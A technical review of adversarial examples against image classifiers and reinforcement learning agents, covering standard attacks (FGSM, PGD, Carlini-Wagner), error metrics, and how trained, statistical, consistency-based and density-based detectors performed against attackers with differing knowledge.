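# Detecting adversarial inputs from single observations, in image classifiers and reinforcement learning agents

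## Adversarial inputs, detectors and how detection is measured

An adversarial input is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a neural network makes a mistake on it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, but speech recognition, malware screening and agents that play games or steer vehicles have the same weakness. Researchers have tried to train networks that answer correctly despite the alteration, with partial success. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) notes that even the best such classifiers had difficulty getting more than 67% of attacked images right on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes.

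The other approach is detection. A detector flags suspicious inputs instead of repairing the model's answers, and the surrounding system then does not act on those answers. Many detectors are single-observation detectors, which use only the input itself to decide whether to flag it. This loses little for a photograph sent to a classifier, since there are often no related inputs before or after it. When an agent acts over many steps, however, each observation depends on the previous situation and what the agent did in it. A sequence detector can use this dependence because it also takes in earlier observations and, where available, the agent's actions.

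### One altered image

The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and raised or lowered its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person.

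Random noise of the same size would almost certainly not have done this. Suppose a single unit in a network multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. Because every shift increases the sum and $n$ can be in the hundreds of thousands, the total change can be large even when $\epsilon$ is small. Random shifts mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for this effect to be the main cause of their vulnerability to adversarial inputs.

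An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon, so studies set a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed under some measure of distance. The two most common measures are the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any one number in the image, and the L2 distance, or Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, shifting each of the roughly 150,000 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.007 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.007 and an L2 distance of about 2.7, whereas turning one greyscale pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in both measures. Readers therefore need to know the measure and the pixel scale to interpret a budget. Neither measure matches human perception exactly, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*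 (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) acknowledges while using both.

Three attacks recur throughout the literature, and all use the gradient of a loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the panda paper, takes one step of full size in that direction:

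$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the network's parameters. It is fast and crude.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the image back inside the budget if needed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came only from the networks they tried and didn't prove the conjecture, but it made PGD the usual test.

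The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. It does not spend a fixed budget but looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $t$ is the class the attacker wants, $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ before conversion to a probability, and $c$ sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. The constant $\kappa$ controls how far the altered image goes past the border between classes, which affects detection. At $\kappa = 0$ the image only just crosses into the wrong class, and a detector might catch it by looking for inputs close to a border. A larger $\kappa$ moves the image well past the border but requires a larger change.

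### A score, a threshold and the option to refuse

Nearly every detector computes a detection score $s(x)$ and flags the input if $s(x) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold set by whoever runs the system. The designer chooses the score, which may be the output of a second network trained on altered and unaltered images, the variation in the classifier's output over about thirty runs with random units switched off, or a measure of how much the input differs from the training data.

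Refusing is attractive because a system only has to detect that it does not have the right answer, without working out what that answer is. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives the examples of a diagnostic model that detects a possible attack and tells the user that further tests are necessary, and a car that comes to a controlled stop or asks a person to take over.

To make this precise, Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treated classifier and detector as one function $f$ with an extra output $\bot$, meaning "refused". For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a budget $\epsilon$, the combined system is robust on $x$ if

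$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \bot\} \text{ for every } \hat{x} \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of } x.$$

The first condition keeps the definition honest. A system that refuses everything is never fooled, and it fails on every unaltered image.

A simple detector that Laidlaw and Feizi analysed shows how the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. It uses a classifier that already has some resistance to attack, and refuses any input whose margin, the distance to the nearest point at which the classifier's answer changes, is at most $\gamma^*$. Let $F(r)$ be the share of unaltered inputs with a margin below $r$, counting the margin as negative where the classifier is wrong. The system then errs on, or refuses, a share $F(\gamma^*)$ of unaltered inputs, and an attacker who can move an input by at most $\epsilon$ can succeed on at most a share $F(\epsilon-\gamma^*)$.

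When $\gamma^* = 0$, the error on unaltered inputs is $F(0)$ and the bound on successful attacks is $F(\epsilon)$. When $\gamma^* = \epsilon$, the two values swap. The difficult inputs are still there, but the higher threshold counts them as wrongly refused inputs instead of successful attacks. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is and on the shape of $F$ between $0$ and $\epsilon$.

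Refusals have drawbacks on altered inputs too, which the definition above leaves out. If a car's classifier refuses a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, somebody may have to step in and adjust the speed. Chen and colleagues examined a detector called CCAT on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an L-infinity budget of 0.4. CCAT did well by the usual measures, refusing 1.82% of unaltered digits and being robust, in the sense just given, on 75.50%. Yet for 99.30% of the test digits, some change of 0.02 or less made it refuse. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working could use such changes. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed penalizing refusals according to the size of the change, with the full penalty for an unaltered input and a smaller one as the alteration grows.

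### What the attacker knows

A detector that works against one attacker may fail against another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors under three assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, adapted from work by Biggio and colleagues.

An unaware, or "zero-knowledge", attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. Researchers test a detector against this attacker by using a strong attack on the classifier alone to generate adversarial inputs, then counting how many the detector flags.

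An informed ("perfect-knowledge") attacker has the detector's parameters as well as the classifier's, and looks for an input that deceives both. The attacker usually adds a term to the attack's objective that is large when the detector would flag the input, then runs the same kind of gradient search as before. If the search fails, the detector may be strong, or the tester may have chosen a term that gradient search cannot easily minimise, as Carlini and Wagner did on their first attempt at one of the ten detectors.

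The partly informed ("limited-knowledge") attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data and crafts inputs that fool it, hoping they will also fool the real detector. They often do, because different networks tend to err on the same adversarial inputs.

A result on one of the three tests can determine the results on the others. A detector that misses an unaware attacker's inputs will also miss those of better-informed attackers. One that withstands every fully informed attack will also withstand partly informed ones, because those attackers know less. The intermediate test is therefore informative only for a detector that succeeds against unaware attackers but fails against fully informed ones. A paper that reports only results against unaware attackers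 shows only the minimum expected of a detector.

### Counting the errors

A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of unaltered inputs it flags. Lowering the detection threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Many papers summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

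The false positive rate depends on the detector and on ordinary data, so a defender can measure it in advance. The true positive rate depends on both the detector and the attack, so the attacker can influence it. A claim such as "the detector catches 95% of adversarial inputs" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attack.

Accuracy alone is nearly useless for judging a detector. In the 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner pointed out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it rarely flags unaltered images, or useless if it flags many of them. They asked for both the true positive and false positive rates, or at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. The area under the ROC curve can also mislead, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. For example, if the scores of altered and unaltered inputs follow two bell curves of equal width,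 an area of 0.90 corresponds to catching only about 30% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

Even 1% is a lot when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial, and that a detector catches 95% of adversarial inputs and flags 1% of the rest. Among 10,000 inputs it raises, on average, 0.95 correct alarms and 99.99 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 99.99} \approx 0.0094,$$

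or about 1 in 106. A better true positive rate barely helps: with 100% detection the figure is 1 in 101. Cutting the false positive rate helps a great deal. At 0.1% about 1 alarm in 12 is real, and at 0.01% about half are. If every alarm stops a car or calls a human operator, the false positive rate decides whether anyone leaves the detector switched on.

### Agents that act over many steps

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the true positions and speeds of all the cars on a road. The agent receives an observation of that state, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that is high when the agent does well. The policy is the function that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it so that the agent collects as much reward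 as possible over an episode, which is one run of the task. An episode's trajectory is the ordered record of its observations and actions.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policy as possible targets of attack. Attacks on observations correspond to adversarial inputs in image classification. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave this case its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is $s$, the attacker shows the agent $\nu(s)$, chosen from a set $B(s)$ of permitted alterations, which serves as the perturbation budget. The agent picks its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the environment moves on from $s$ with probabilities $p(s' \mid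 s, a)$, so the attacker changes what the agent sees without changing the environment itself. For example, a car with a falsified GPS reading can hit a wall by following a route that would be safe from the reported position.

How much damage this can do depends on how strongly the policy reacts to permitted alterations. Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss in expected reward is at most a constant times the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted alteration can cause. The constant is

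$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At the common value $\gamma = 0.99$ this comes to nearly 20,000 times $R_{\max}$, while total reward can never vary by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The guarantee then has content only if no alteration shifts the action probabilities by more than about one percentage point. Small errors can add up over many steps, and the theorem allows for the worst case.

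A toy environment in the same paper has three states. The best ordinary policy takes one action in the first state and a different one in the other two. The attacker shows the agent the second state when it is in the first, and the first state when it is in either of the others. The agent then picks the wrong action in every state and collects no reward. Every observation it receives is a genuine state of the environment, so a single-observation detector has nothing abnormal to find. A rule that also used the previous state and the last action might detect that the apparent move between states was impossible or unlikely.

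That attacker has unusually few constraints, because it may replace the true state with an entirely different one. If an attacker can instead change each pixel by only a few grey levels, an altered video frame usually remains a slightly odd version of the true frame. This gives a single-frame detector something to look for, though how much it finds has to be measured experimentally.

True positives are also harder to define for agents than for image classifiers. An altered image can be judged by whether the classifier mislabels it, but an altered observation may leave an agent's action unchanged, change the action without reducing reward, or reduce reward only many steps later. Studies differ on which of these cases they count as adversarial inputs, so their true positive rates differ too.

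Besides single inputs and whole trajectories, a detector can examine a set of inputs or a query history. Some statistical tests check whether a set of images as a whole comes from the same distribution as ordinary data. They ignore order and do not identify which images are adversarial. Other detectors examine a query history, the series of inputs that one user sends to a model. An attacker without access to gradients has to try many variants of the same image, and this search may be detectable even if the final image is not. The observations in a trajectory are also ordered, and the agent's own actions help determine what it should see next.

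Error rates from these settings are not comparable without conversion. A detector with a 1% false positive rate per observation will raise ten false alarms, on average, in an unattacked episode of 1,000 steps. These may well be clustered, since neighbouring frames look alike, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of episodes still raises far fewer false alarms than one that wrongly flags 1% of frames.

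## Trained detectors and consistency checks: results against attackers unaware of them

The most direct way to build a detector is to attack thousands of images, then train a network to tell the altered copies from the originals. Other detectors look for unusual statistics in the image, or slightly disturb the input or the network and measure how much the output changes. Most of these designs date from 2016 to 2019, and their inventors often reported near-perfect detection. Carlini and Wagner retested ten detectors using a stronger attack, with the attacker still unaware of the detector, and six did much worse than their inventors had believed.

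### Training a network to recognise attacks

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave the classifier one extra output. They trained an ordinary classifier with $N$ classes, attacked it to get an altered copy of each training image, and labelled every copy $N+1$. Then they trained a new network on originals and copies together, with two originals for each copy. The new network flags an image when $N+1$ is its most likely class, so the detection score is in effect

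$$s(x) = Z(x)_{N+1} - \max_{i \le N} Z(x)_i,$$

the lead of the extra class over its strongest rival, with a threshold of zero.

They expected this to work because, if adversarial inputs followed the same distribution as the training data, the classifier would get them right. It gets them wrong, so they argued that the distributions differ and that a network should be able to learn the difference. The last step is doubtful. The distributions must differ in how often the classifier errs on them, but a detector can't see that difference without the correct labels, which it doesn't have. We can only find out by experiment whether the distributions also differ in some way that a network can detect from the image alone.

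On MNIST, the extra class flagged 0.5% of unaltered digits and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less. Grosse and colleagues' closest test of an unaware attacker used attacks computed on a separate network without the extra class. The detector flagged every FGSM image with a budget of 0.275, and 97% of images from the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few selected pixels instead of small changes to all of them. The true positive rate alone can understate how well the defence works. At a smaller FGSM budget of 0.1, the detector flagged only 56% of images, but the network classified nearly all the rest correctly, and just 1.6% of the attacks succeeded.

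Detection depended heavily on which attack was used in training. A network trained on JSMA images flagged 96.6% of FGSM images at 0.275, but one trained on FGSM images flagged only 9.63% of JSMA images. Grosse and colleagues computed these attacks on the network with the extra class, so the second figure reflects both an unfamiliar attack and an attacker with access to the defended model. Access alone is unlikely to explain the low figure, because a network trained on JSMA images flagged about 84% of JSMA images from an attacker with the same access.

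In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained a separate network to classify images as altered or unaltered. The detection score is the probability that this network assigns to "altered". An operator can add the detector to a working system without retraining anything else. The paper reports an accuracy above 99%, but also limits on how well the method generalises.

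In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) built a detector that uses what the classifier has already computed, whereas both previous detectors start from the pixels. They froze a trained classifier, attached a small side network to one of its inner layers, and trained only the side network, on equal numbers of original and altered images. The side network's output $p_{\text{adv}}$, between 0 and 1, is the detection score. An inner layer is a sensible place to look because an alteration too faint to see in the pixels must grow as it passes through the network to change the answer. A middle layer worked best against most attacks. At that depth, the network has extracted some abstract features but still keeps the full spatial detail.

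On CIFAR-10, this detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for attacks that pushed it below 10%. Larger alterations reduced the classifier's accuracy more and were easier to detect. Altered images made up half of each test set, so a detector accuracy of 90% is compatible with any false positive rate from 0 to 20%.

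Metzen and colleagues also tested how well a detector trained on one attack detects another. Besides FGSM, they used an iterative version of it, similar to PGD, and DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier with a linear one and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. The table gives detector accuracy in percent on ten classes of ImageNet, a large set of photographs; random guessing would give 50.

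| Trained on | FGSM | Iterative, L-infinity | Iterative, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89 | 84 | 66 | 61 | 80 |
| Iterative, L-infinity | 88 | 87 | 74 | 66 | 83 |
| Iterative, L2 | 63 | 61 | 90 | 78 | 69 |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84 | 81 | 88 | 85 | 83 |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 89 | 89 | 87 | 81 | 91 |

On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool generalised badly, and those trained on the iterative attack did better. Detectors trained on small alterations also worked on larger ones, but not the other way round. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review, concluded that no detector of this type is universal and that a defender would need several, for different attacks and settings.

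In the ImageNet experiments, a detector trained on the iterative L2 attack at its smallest budget did no better than guessing on that same attack. A detector trained on the attack with three times the budget recognised the smaller alterations with 78% accuracy, so they were detectable and the first detector had failed to learn to detect them.

### The same detectors against a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt these three detectors and confirmed the good results against FGSM and JSMA. The pixel-based designs detected nearly 100% of the adversarial inputs, and the inner-layer design detected 99%. They then tested the detectors against their own attack.

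On MNIST, with the detectors trained on the new attack, little changed. The extra class caught 98.5% of adversarial digits, and the network classified half of the remainder correctly. Gong's separate network was 98% accurate. On CIFAR-10 both designs did much worse, flagging 40% of unaltered images in order to catch 70% of attacks. Neither team had claimed that its method worked on CIFAR-10, but the result limits the significance of the MNIST numbers.

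The size of the alterations probably explains much of the gap. To fool an undefended classifier, the attack needed an average L2 change of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over every value in the image, that is about 0.073 per value on MNIST (784 values) and 0.003 on CIFAR-10 (3,072 values), on a scale from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 change is less than one step in an 8-bit image file. Faint noise is also more conspicuous on the flat black background of an MNIST digit than in a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has texture nearly everywhere.

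Metzen's detector was built for CIFAR-10, so its result is more informative. Its true positive rate fell from 99% on the simple attacks to 81%, at a false positive rate of 28%. That is an accuracy of about 76%, the measure Metzen and colleagues used. Carlini and Wagner add that the detector was very hard to train, and that these figures are for the best one they got after trying several optimisers and settings. Given the ImageNet failure above, a more patient team might have found a better detector, but it would have needed to be far better, because a 28% false positive rate is too high for practical use.

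FGSM is easy to detect because its equal-sized shifts in pixel values leave a regular pattern that ordinary photographs lack. Goodfellow and colleagues devised it to illustrate their argument about linearity, not to evade detection. A detector trained and tested on FGSM may learn very little beyond that pattern.

Later designs tried to extract more information from the inner layers. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) put a small detector on every hidden layer and combined their outputs, on the grounds that different alterations show up at different depths. The average accuracy over four attacks was 92.74% on one dataset and 90.53% on another. These averages are respectable, but an attacker picks a single attack, so the lowest of the four accuracies would be more useful.

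### Principal components and the black border of MNIST

Some detectors use a simpler statistical description of the data in place of the trained network. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions, called components, by how much a set of images varies along them. The images hardly vary at all along the last components. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) reports that adversarial images have unusually large coefficients on these late components, so the size of those coefficients can serve as the detection score.

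To check this, Carlini and Wagner computed the average size of each coefficient,

$$S(j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\mathrm{PCA}(X_i)_j\right|,$$

over $N$ unaltered digits $X_i$, and again over adversarial ones. On MNIST they found just what Hendrycks and Gimpel had described. The two curves coincide for the early components and separate clearly for the late ones, and the detector does catch an unaware attacker.

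The cause was the black border around the digits. Each MNIST digit is centred on a 28 by 28 grid, so the pixels near the edge are black in practically every image. Pixels that never vary end up in the last principal components, and the last 74 of the 784 together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set. An attack that follows the gradient changes border pixels too, turning some of them very slightly grey. The change is invisible to a person but enormous compared with the natural variation in those pixels, which is almost exactly zero. The detector was therefore responding to how the dataset was prepared. On CIFAR-10, which has no black border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

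The MNIST result is the clearest example of a problem that affects every test against an unaware attacker. The attack's objective rewards only a wrong answer and a small change, so the altered images may carry other traces that the attack wasn't designed to avoid. A detector that finds such a trace will score very well, but the score alone doesn't show whether the trace is necessary to fool the classifier or a by-product of one attack on one dataset. An attacker who knew about the MNIST detector might only have needed to leave the border unchanged.

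Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, applied PCA to the outputs of the inner layers instead. A linear classifier at each layer classifies the components, and the system accepts an image only if every classifier accepts it. Each classifier in this cascade must produce very few false positives, because they accumulate. On ImageNet, against an early attack called L-BFGS, the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial images with no false positives.

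Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the first stage caught 62% of adversarial images on MNIST at a false positive rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10 at 40%. The full cascade rejected 92% of unaltered MNIST digits and 98% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. False positives accumulate across stages. If each stage independently flagged 37% of unaltered inputs, five stages would flag 90% of them. Carlini and Wagner changed the dataset as well as the attack, so the stronger attack may not explain all of the drop in performance.

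### Testing how stable the answer is

Consistency checks instead rely on the idea that the wrong answer an attack produces may be fragile. An attack searches for a precise alteration that fools a specific network, so a small disturbance may change the wrong answer when it would not change a correct one.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, disturbed the network. Dropout, normally a training technique, switches off a random selection of units. They left it on at test time, ran the same image through the network $L$ times, and measured how much the outputs disagreed:

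$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|F_i(x)\|_2^2 \;-\; \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}F_i(x)\Big\|_2^2,$$

where $F_i(x)$ is the list of class probabilities in run $i$. This is the variance of each class probability over the runs, added up over the classes. It is zero if every run agrees, and 0.5 if half the runs are certain of one class and half of another. (The same team also proposed a density-based score, which belongs with the methods of the next section.)

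Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02. Two class probabilities that each had a standard deviation of ten percentage points would reach that threshold. On MNIST, the check caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images with fewer than 1% false positives, and 75% of images from the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, where nearly every other method had failed, it caught 95%, but they did not report the false positive rate for that result, though they advise others to report it.

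Carlini and Wagner also re-tested a statistical test by Grosse and colleagues, which compares the pixels of a suspicious set of images with those of an ordinary set. Grosse and colleagues had found that 50 to 100 adversarial digits were enough for a confident verdict. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the test failed with 100 digits, and it failed on CIFAR-10 even with all 10,000 test images. Carlini and Wagner inferred that statistical tests would need significant changes to detect adversarial inputs at all. But if dropout separates most of the same kind of images one at a time, as the 95% result suggests, the difference between the two distributions can't be that small. The set test probably failed because it compared pixels, when the difference was in how the network responds to them.

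A defender can also disturb the input. Li and Li blurred each image by replacing every pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it. This undid 80% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks in which the image had only just crossed into the wrong class. An attacker could make the attack survive the blur by raising $\kappa$, which pushes the image further into the wrong class, but this took about three times the L2 distortion. Raising $\kappa$ requires no knowledge of any detector, so a test against the Carlini-Wagner attack covers only the $\kappa$ that the tester chose.

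Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares a classifier's predictions for an image before and after simplifying it, for instance by smoothing it or reducing the number of colour levels. The distance between the two predictions is the score, and the detector flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The method requires no adversarial training data, only a simplification that leaves predictions for ordinary images mostly unchanged.

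The most refined version of the idea comes from Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*. They added random noise to the input and recorded the direction in which the class scores moved, whether or not the final answer changed. Say the classifier assigns class $y$ to image $x$. For every other class $z$, the log-odds are the difference between the two raw scores, $f_{y,z}(x) = Z(x)_z - Z(x)_y$, and they are negative as long as $y$ is ahead. The test has four steps:

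1. Add noise $\eta$ to the image many times and compute each shift $f_{y,z}(x+\eta) - f_{y,z}(x)$.
2. Subtract the mean shift $\mu_{y,z}$ for ordinary training images of that class pair, and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$.
3. Average over the noise samples to get a standardised score $\bar g_{y,z}(x)$.
4. Flag the image if $\max_{z\neq y}\{\bar g_{y,z}(x)-\tau_{y,z}\} \ge 0$, with each threshold $\tau_{y,z}$ set to keep false positives at, say, 1%.

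Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog", with raw scores of 9 for dog and 6 for cat. The log-odds of cat against dog are $-3$. With noise added to the picture, the scores average 7 for dog and 7.5 for cat, so the log-odds rise by 3.5. If ordinary dog pictures show a rise of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised score is $(3.5-0.4)/0.5 = 6.2$, far outside the normal range. The noise has partly undone the attack by moving the scores back towards the true class. This shift also suggests what the true class was, so the method can answer with the class $z$ whose standardised score exceeds its threshold by the most.

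Roth and colleagues tested this against PGD, using the smallest budget at which almost all attacks succeeded. The test caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with under 1% false positives, and 99% on ImageNet with 1% false positives. On CIFAR-10, their correction method restored accuracy on attacked images to 92%. The detection rate hardly changed between 10 and 1,000 attack steps. The basic test avoids the transfer problem of trained detectors because its thresholds don't depend on any particular attack.

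The test still depends on Roth and colleagues' stated conjecture that common attacks find alterations that overfit to the exact image and don't survive noise. Their experiments support this for the attacks they ran. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) repeats the objection that a test built around certain adversarial inputs may not work for all of them, and notes that attackers who knew about this test later exposed flaws in it. Against unaware attackers, though, these checks have the better record on natural images, plausibly because fragility under noise is closer to what makes an attack work than a grey border or a uniform pixel pattern is.

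### FeatureLens and attacks unseen in training

Researchers have since returned to trained detectors that use only the image. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image to 51 numbers and gives them to a small classifier with between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters. Nine of the numbers describe the image's frequency spectrum, such as how much of its energy lies in fine detail and how evenly the energy is spread. Another 39 describe how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel and in which directions. Two describe edges and texture, and the last measures how far the image lies from a reference set of ordinary images. The detector uses no information from the network under attack, so it can be used with any classifier.

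Yang and colleagues used FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DAmageNet, a collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. For each, they assembled 6,000 images, half of them altered, and trained three kinds of classifier: a support vector machine, a small neural network, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. When training and testing used the same attack, accuracy ranged from 97.8% to 99.85%.

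The tests on unseen attacks are more interesting, because earlier detectors had transferred unevenly. The lowest accuracy was 86.17%, for the small neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet. XGBoost averaged between 92.4% and 98.1%, depending on the training attack. A rival detector that clusters patterns of active units inside the classifier fell from over 98% on familiar attacks to about 85% on unfamiliar ones. These averages are slightly high for all the detectors, because they include a mixed test set that contains the training attack. Yang and colleagues name XGBoost as the best overall. It has the largest area under the ROC curve, but the support vector machine is more accurate in their results, at about 97% against 95%.

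In the case with 86.17% accuracy, the area under the ROC curve is 99.19%, so the detector still ranks nearly all altered images above nearly all ordinary ones, but its threshold no longer falls between the two groups. The detector missed about 28% of the attacks if every error was a miss, or flagged about 28% of ordinary images if every error was a false alarm. Choosing the threshold from ordinary images alone, at a fixed false positive rate, might recover much of the lost accuracy. The true positive rate at 1% false positives would show whether it does, but the main comparisons use accuracy, the area under the curve and the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

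There are reasons to be careful with these results. Yang and colleagues describe DAmageNet as reserved for testing, yet they also report detectors trained on it. They offer a proof that adversarial and ordinary images are linearly separable in the space of 51 features, but it uses a separate dividing line for each pair of original and altered image, which is possible for any two distinct points. A detector needs one line that works for all the pairs, and the proof doesn't show that such a line exists.

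The MNIST border is also relevant here. The features that matter most to XGBoost include the share of energy at middle frequencies and the spread of the spectrum. Resizing, rounding or compressing an image changes these quantities, so a difference in how the altered and unaltered files were prepared could produce high accuracy on its own. Success on several attacks makes that explanation less likely only if each set of altered images was prepared differently. None of the four attacks takes the 51 features into account. The transfer results are good evidence that these existing attacks leave similar traces in the spectrum, which is useful against people who run off-the-shelf tools. They are much weaker evidence that the detector would catch an attack designed to keep the spectrum natural.

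False positive rates can also fail to transfer to new data, even without an attacker. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector for particle physics classifiers that was trained entirely on simulated collisions, some of them altered. At strict thresholds, it wrongly flagged around 20% of unaltered real collisions, recorded by the CMS experiment in 2012, as adversarial. A false positive rate measured in advance is therefore reliable only if the test data resemble the data the detector will be used on.

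## Density and out-of-distribution scores: what they measure and what they miss

Trained detectors need examples of attacks, and they tend to recognise only the kinds they were trained on. Density scores instead use ordinary data to estimate how common similar inputs are among the training images, and the detector flags the rare ones. If attacks always produced rare inputs, one such score could catch them all, including those not yet invented.

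Natural images take up a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, which many researchers picture as a thin curved surface, the data manifold. Moving along the surface can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. An attack changes the classifier's answer without changing what the picture shows, so Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that it pushes the image off the surface. They made this argument in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, where they also proposed the dropout check.

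This is plausible but doesn't strictly follow. A slight change of lighting keeps the image on the surface without changing what it shows, and a classifier can still misclassify the result. Leaving the surface doesn't prove an attack either, since faint random noise also moves an image off it and is usually harmless.

An input can be typical or unusual relative to the training data, and altered or unaltered, which gives four cases. A clear photograph of a cat is typical and unaltered. A photograph of a cat in thick fog may be unusual even though nobody altered it, and a density score that flags it raises a false alarm. An FGSM image is altered, and its regular pixel pattern makes it unusual, which is the case these scores are meant to detect. The scores miss inputs that are altered but typical. The three-state environment in the first section is an extreme example, because its attacker shows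 the agent only genuine states.

If a defender knew both the density $p(x)$ of ordinary images and the density $q(x)$ of attacked ones, the best rule would flag an image when $q(x)/p(x)$ is high. Flagging images with low $p(x)$ is equivalent only if $q(x)$ is constant. Real attacks start from a natural image and change it slightly, so $q(x)$ is not constant, and only experiments can show how much worse detection is when the defender uses $p(x)$ alone.

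### Density and distance in a hidden layer

Feinman and colleagues estimated density from the outputs of the classifier's last hidden layer, where they expected the surface for each class to be simpler than in pixels. If the classifier assigns class $t$ to image $x$, the kernel density is

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $X_t$ is the set of training images of class $t$, $\phi$ gives the hidden layer's outputs and $\sigma$ is a bandwidth. A training image contributes nearly 1 if its features are much closer than $\sigma$ and nearly 0 if they are several times $\sigma$ away. The detector flags $x$ if $K(x)$ is low. The minus sign is essential. Carlini and Wagner printed the formula without it, presumably by mistake, and in that form the most remote inputs would get the highest density.

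Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through the steps of the basic iterative method (BIM), the iterative version of FGSM. The density under the correct class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the classifier's prediction changed. They had expected this, since the attack should move a digit towards the wrong class's surface but not onto it. The rise is a weakness for the detector, because after a successful attack it computes the density under the wrong class, which the attack has been raising.

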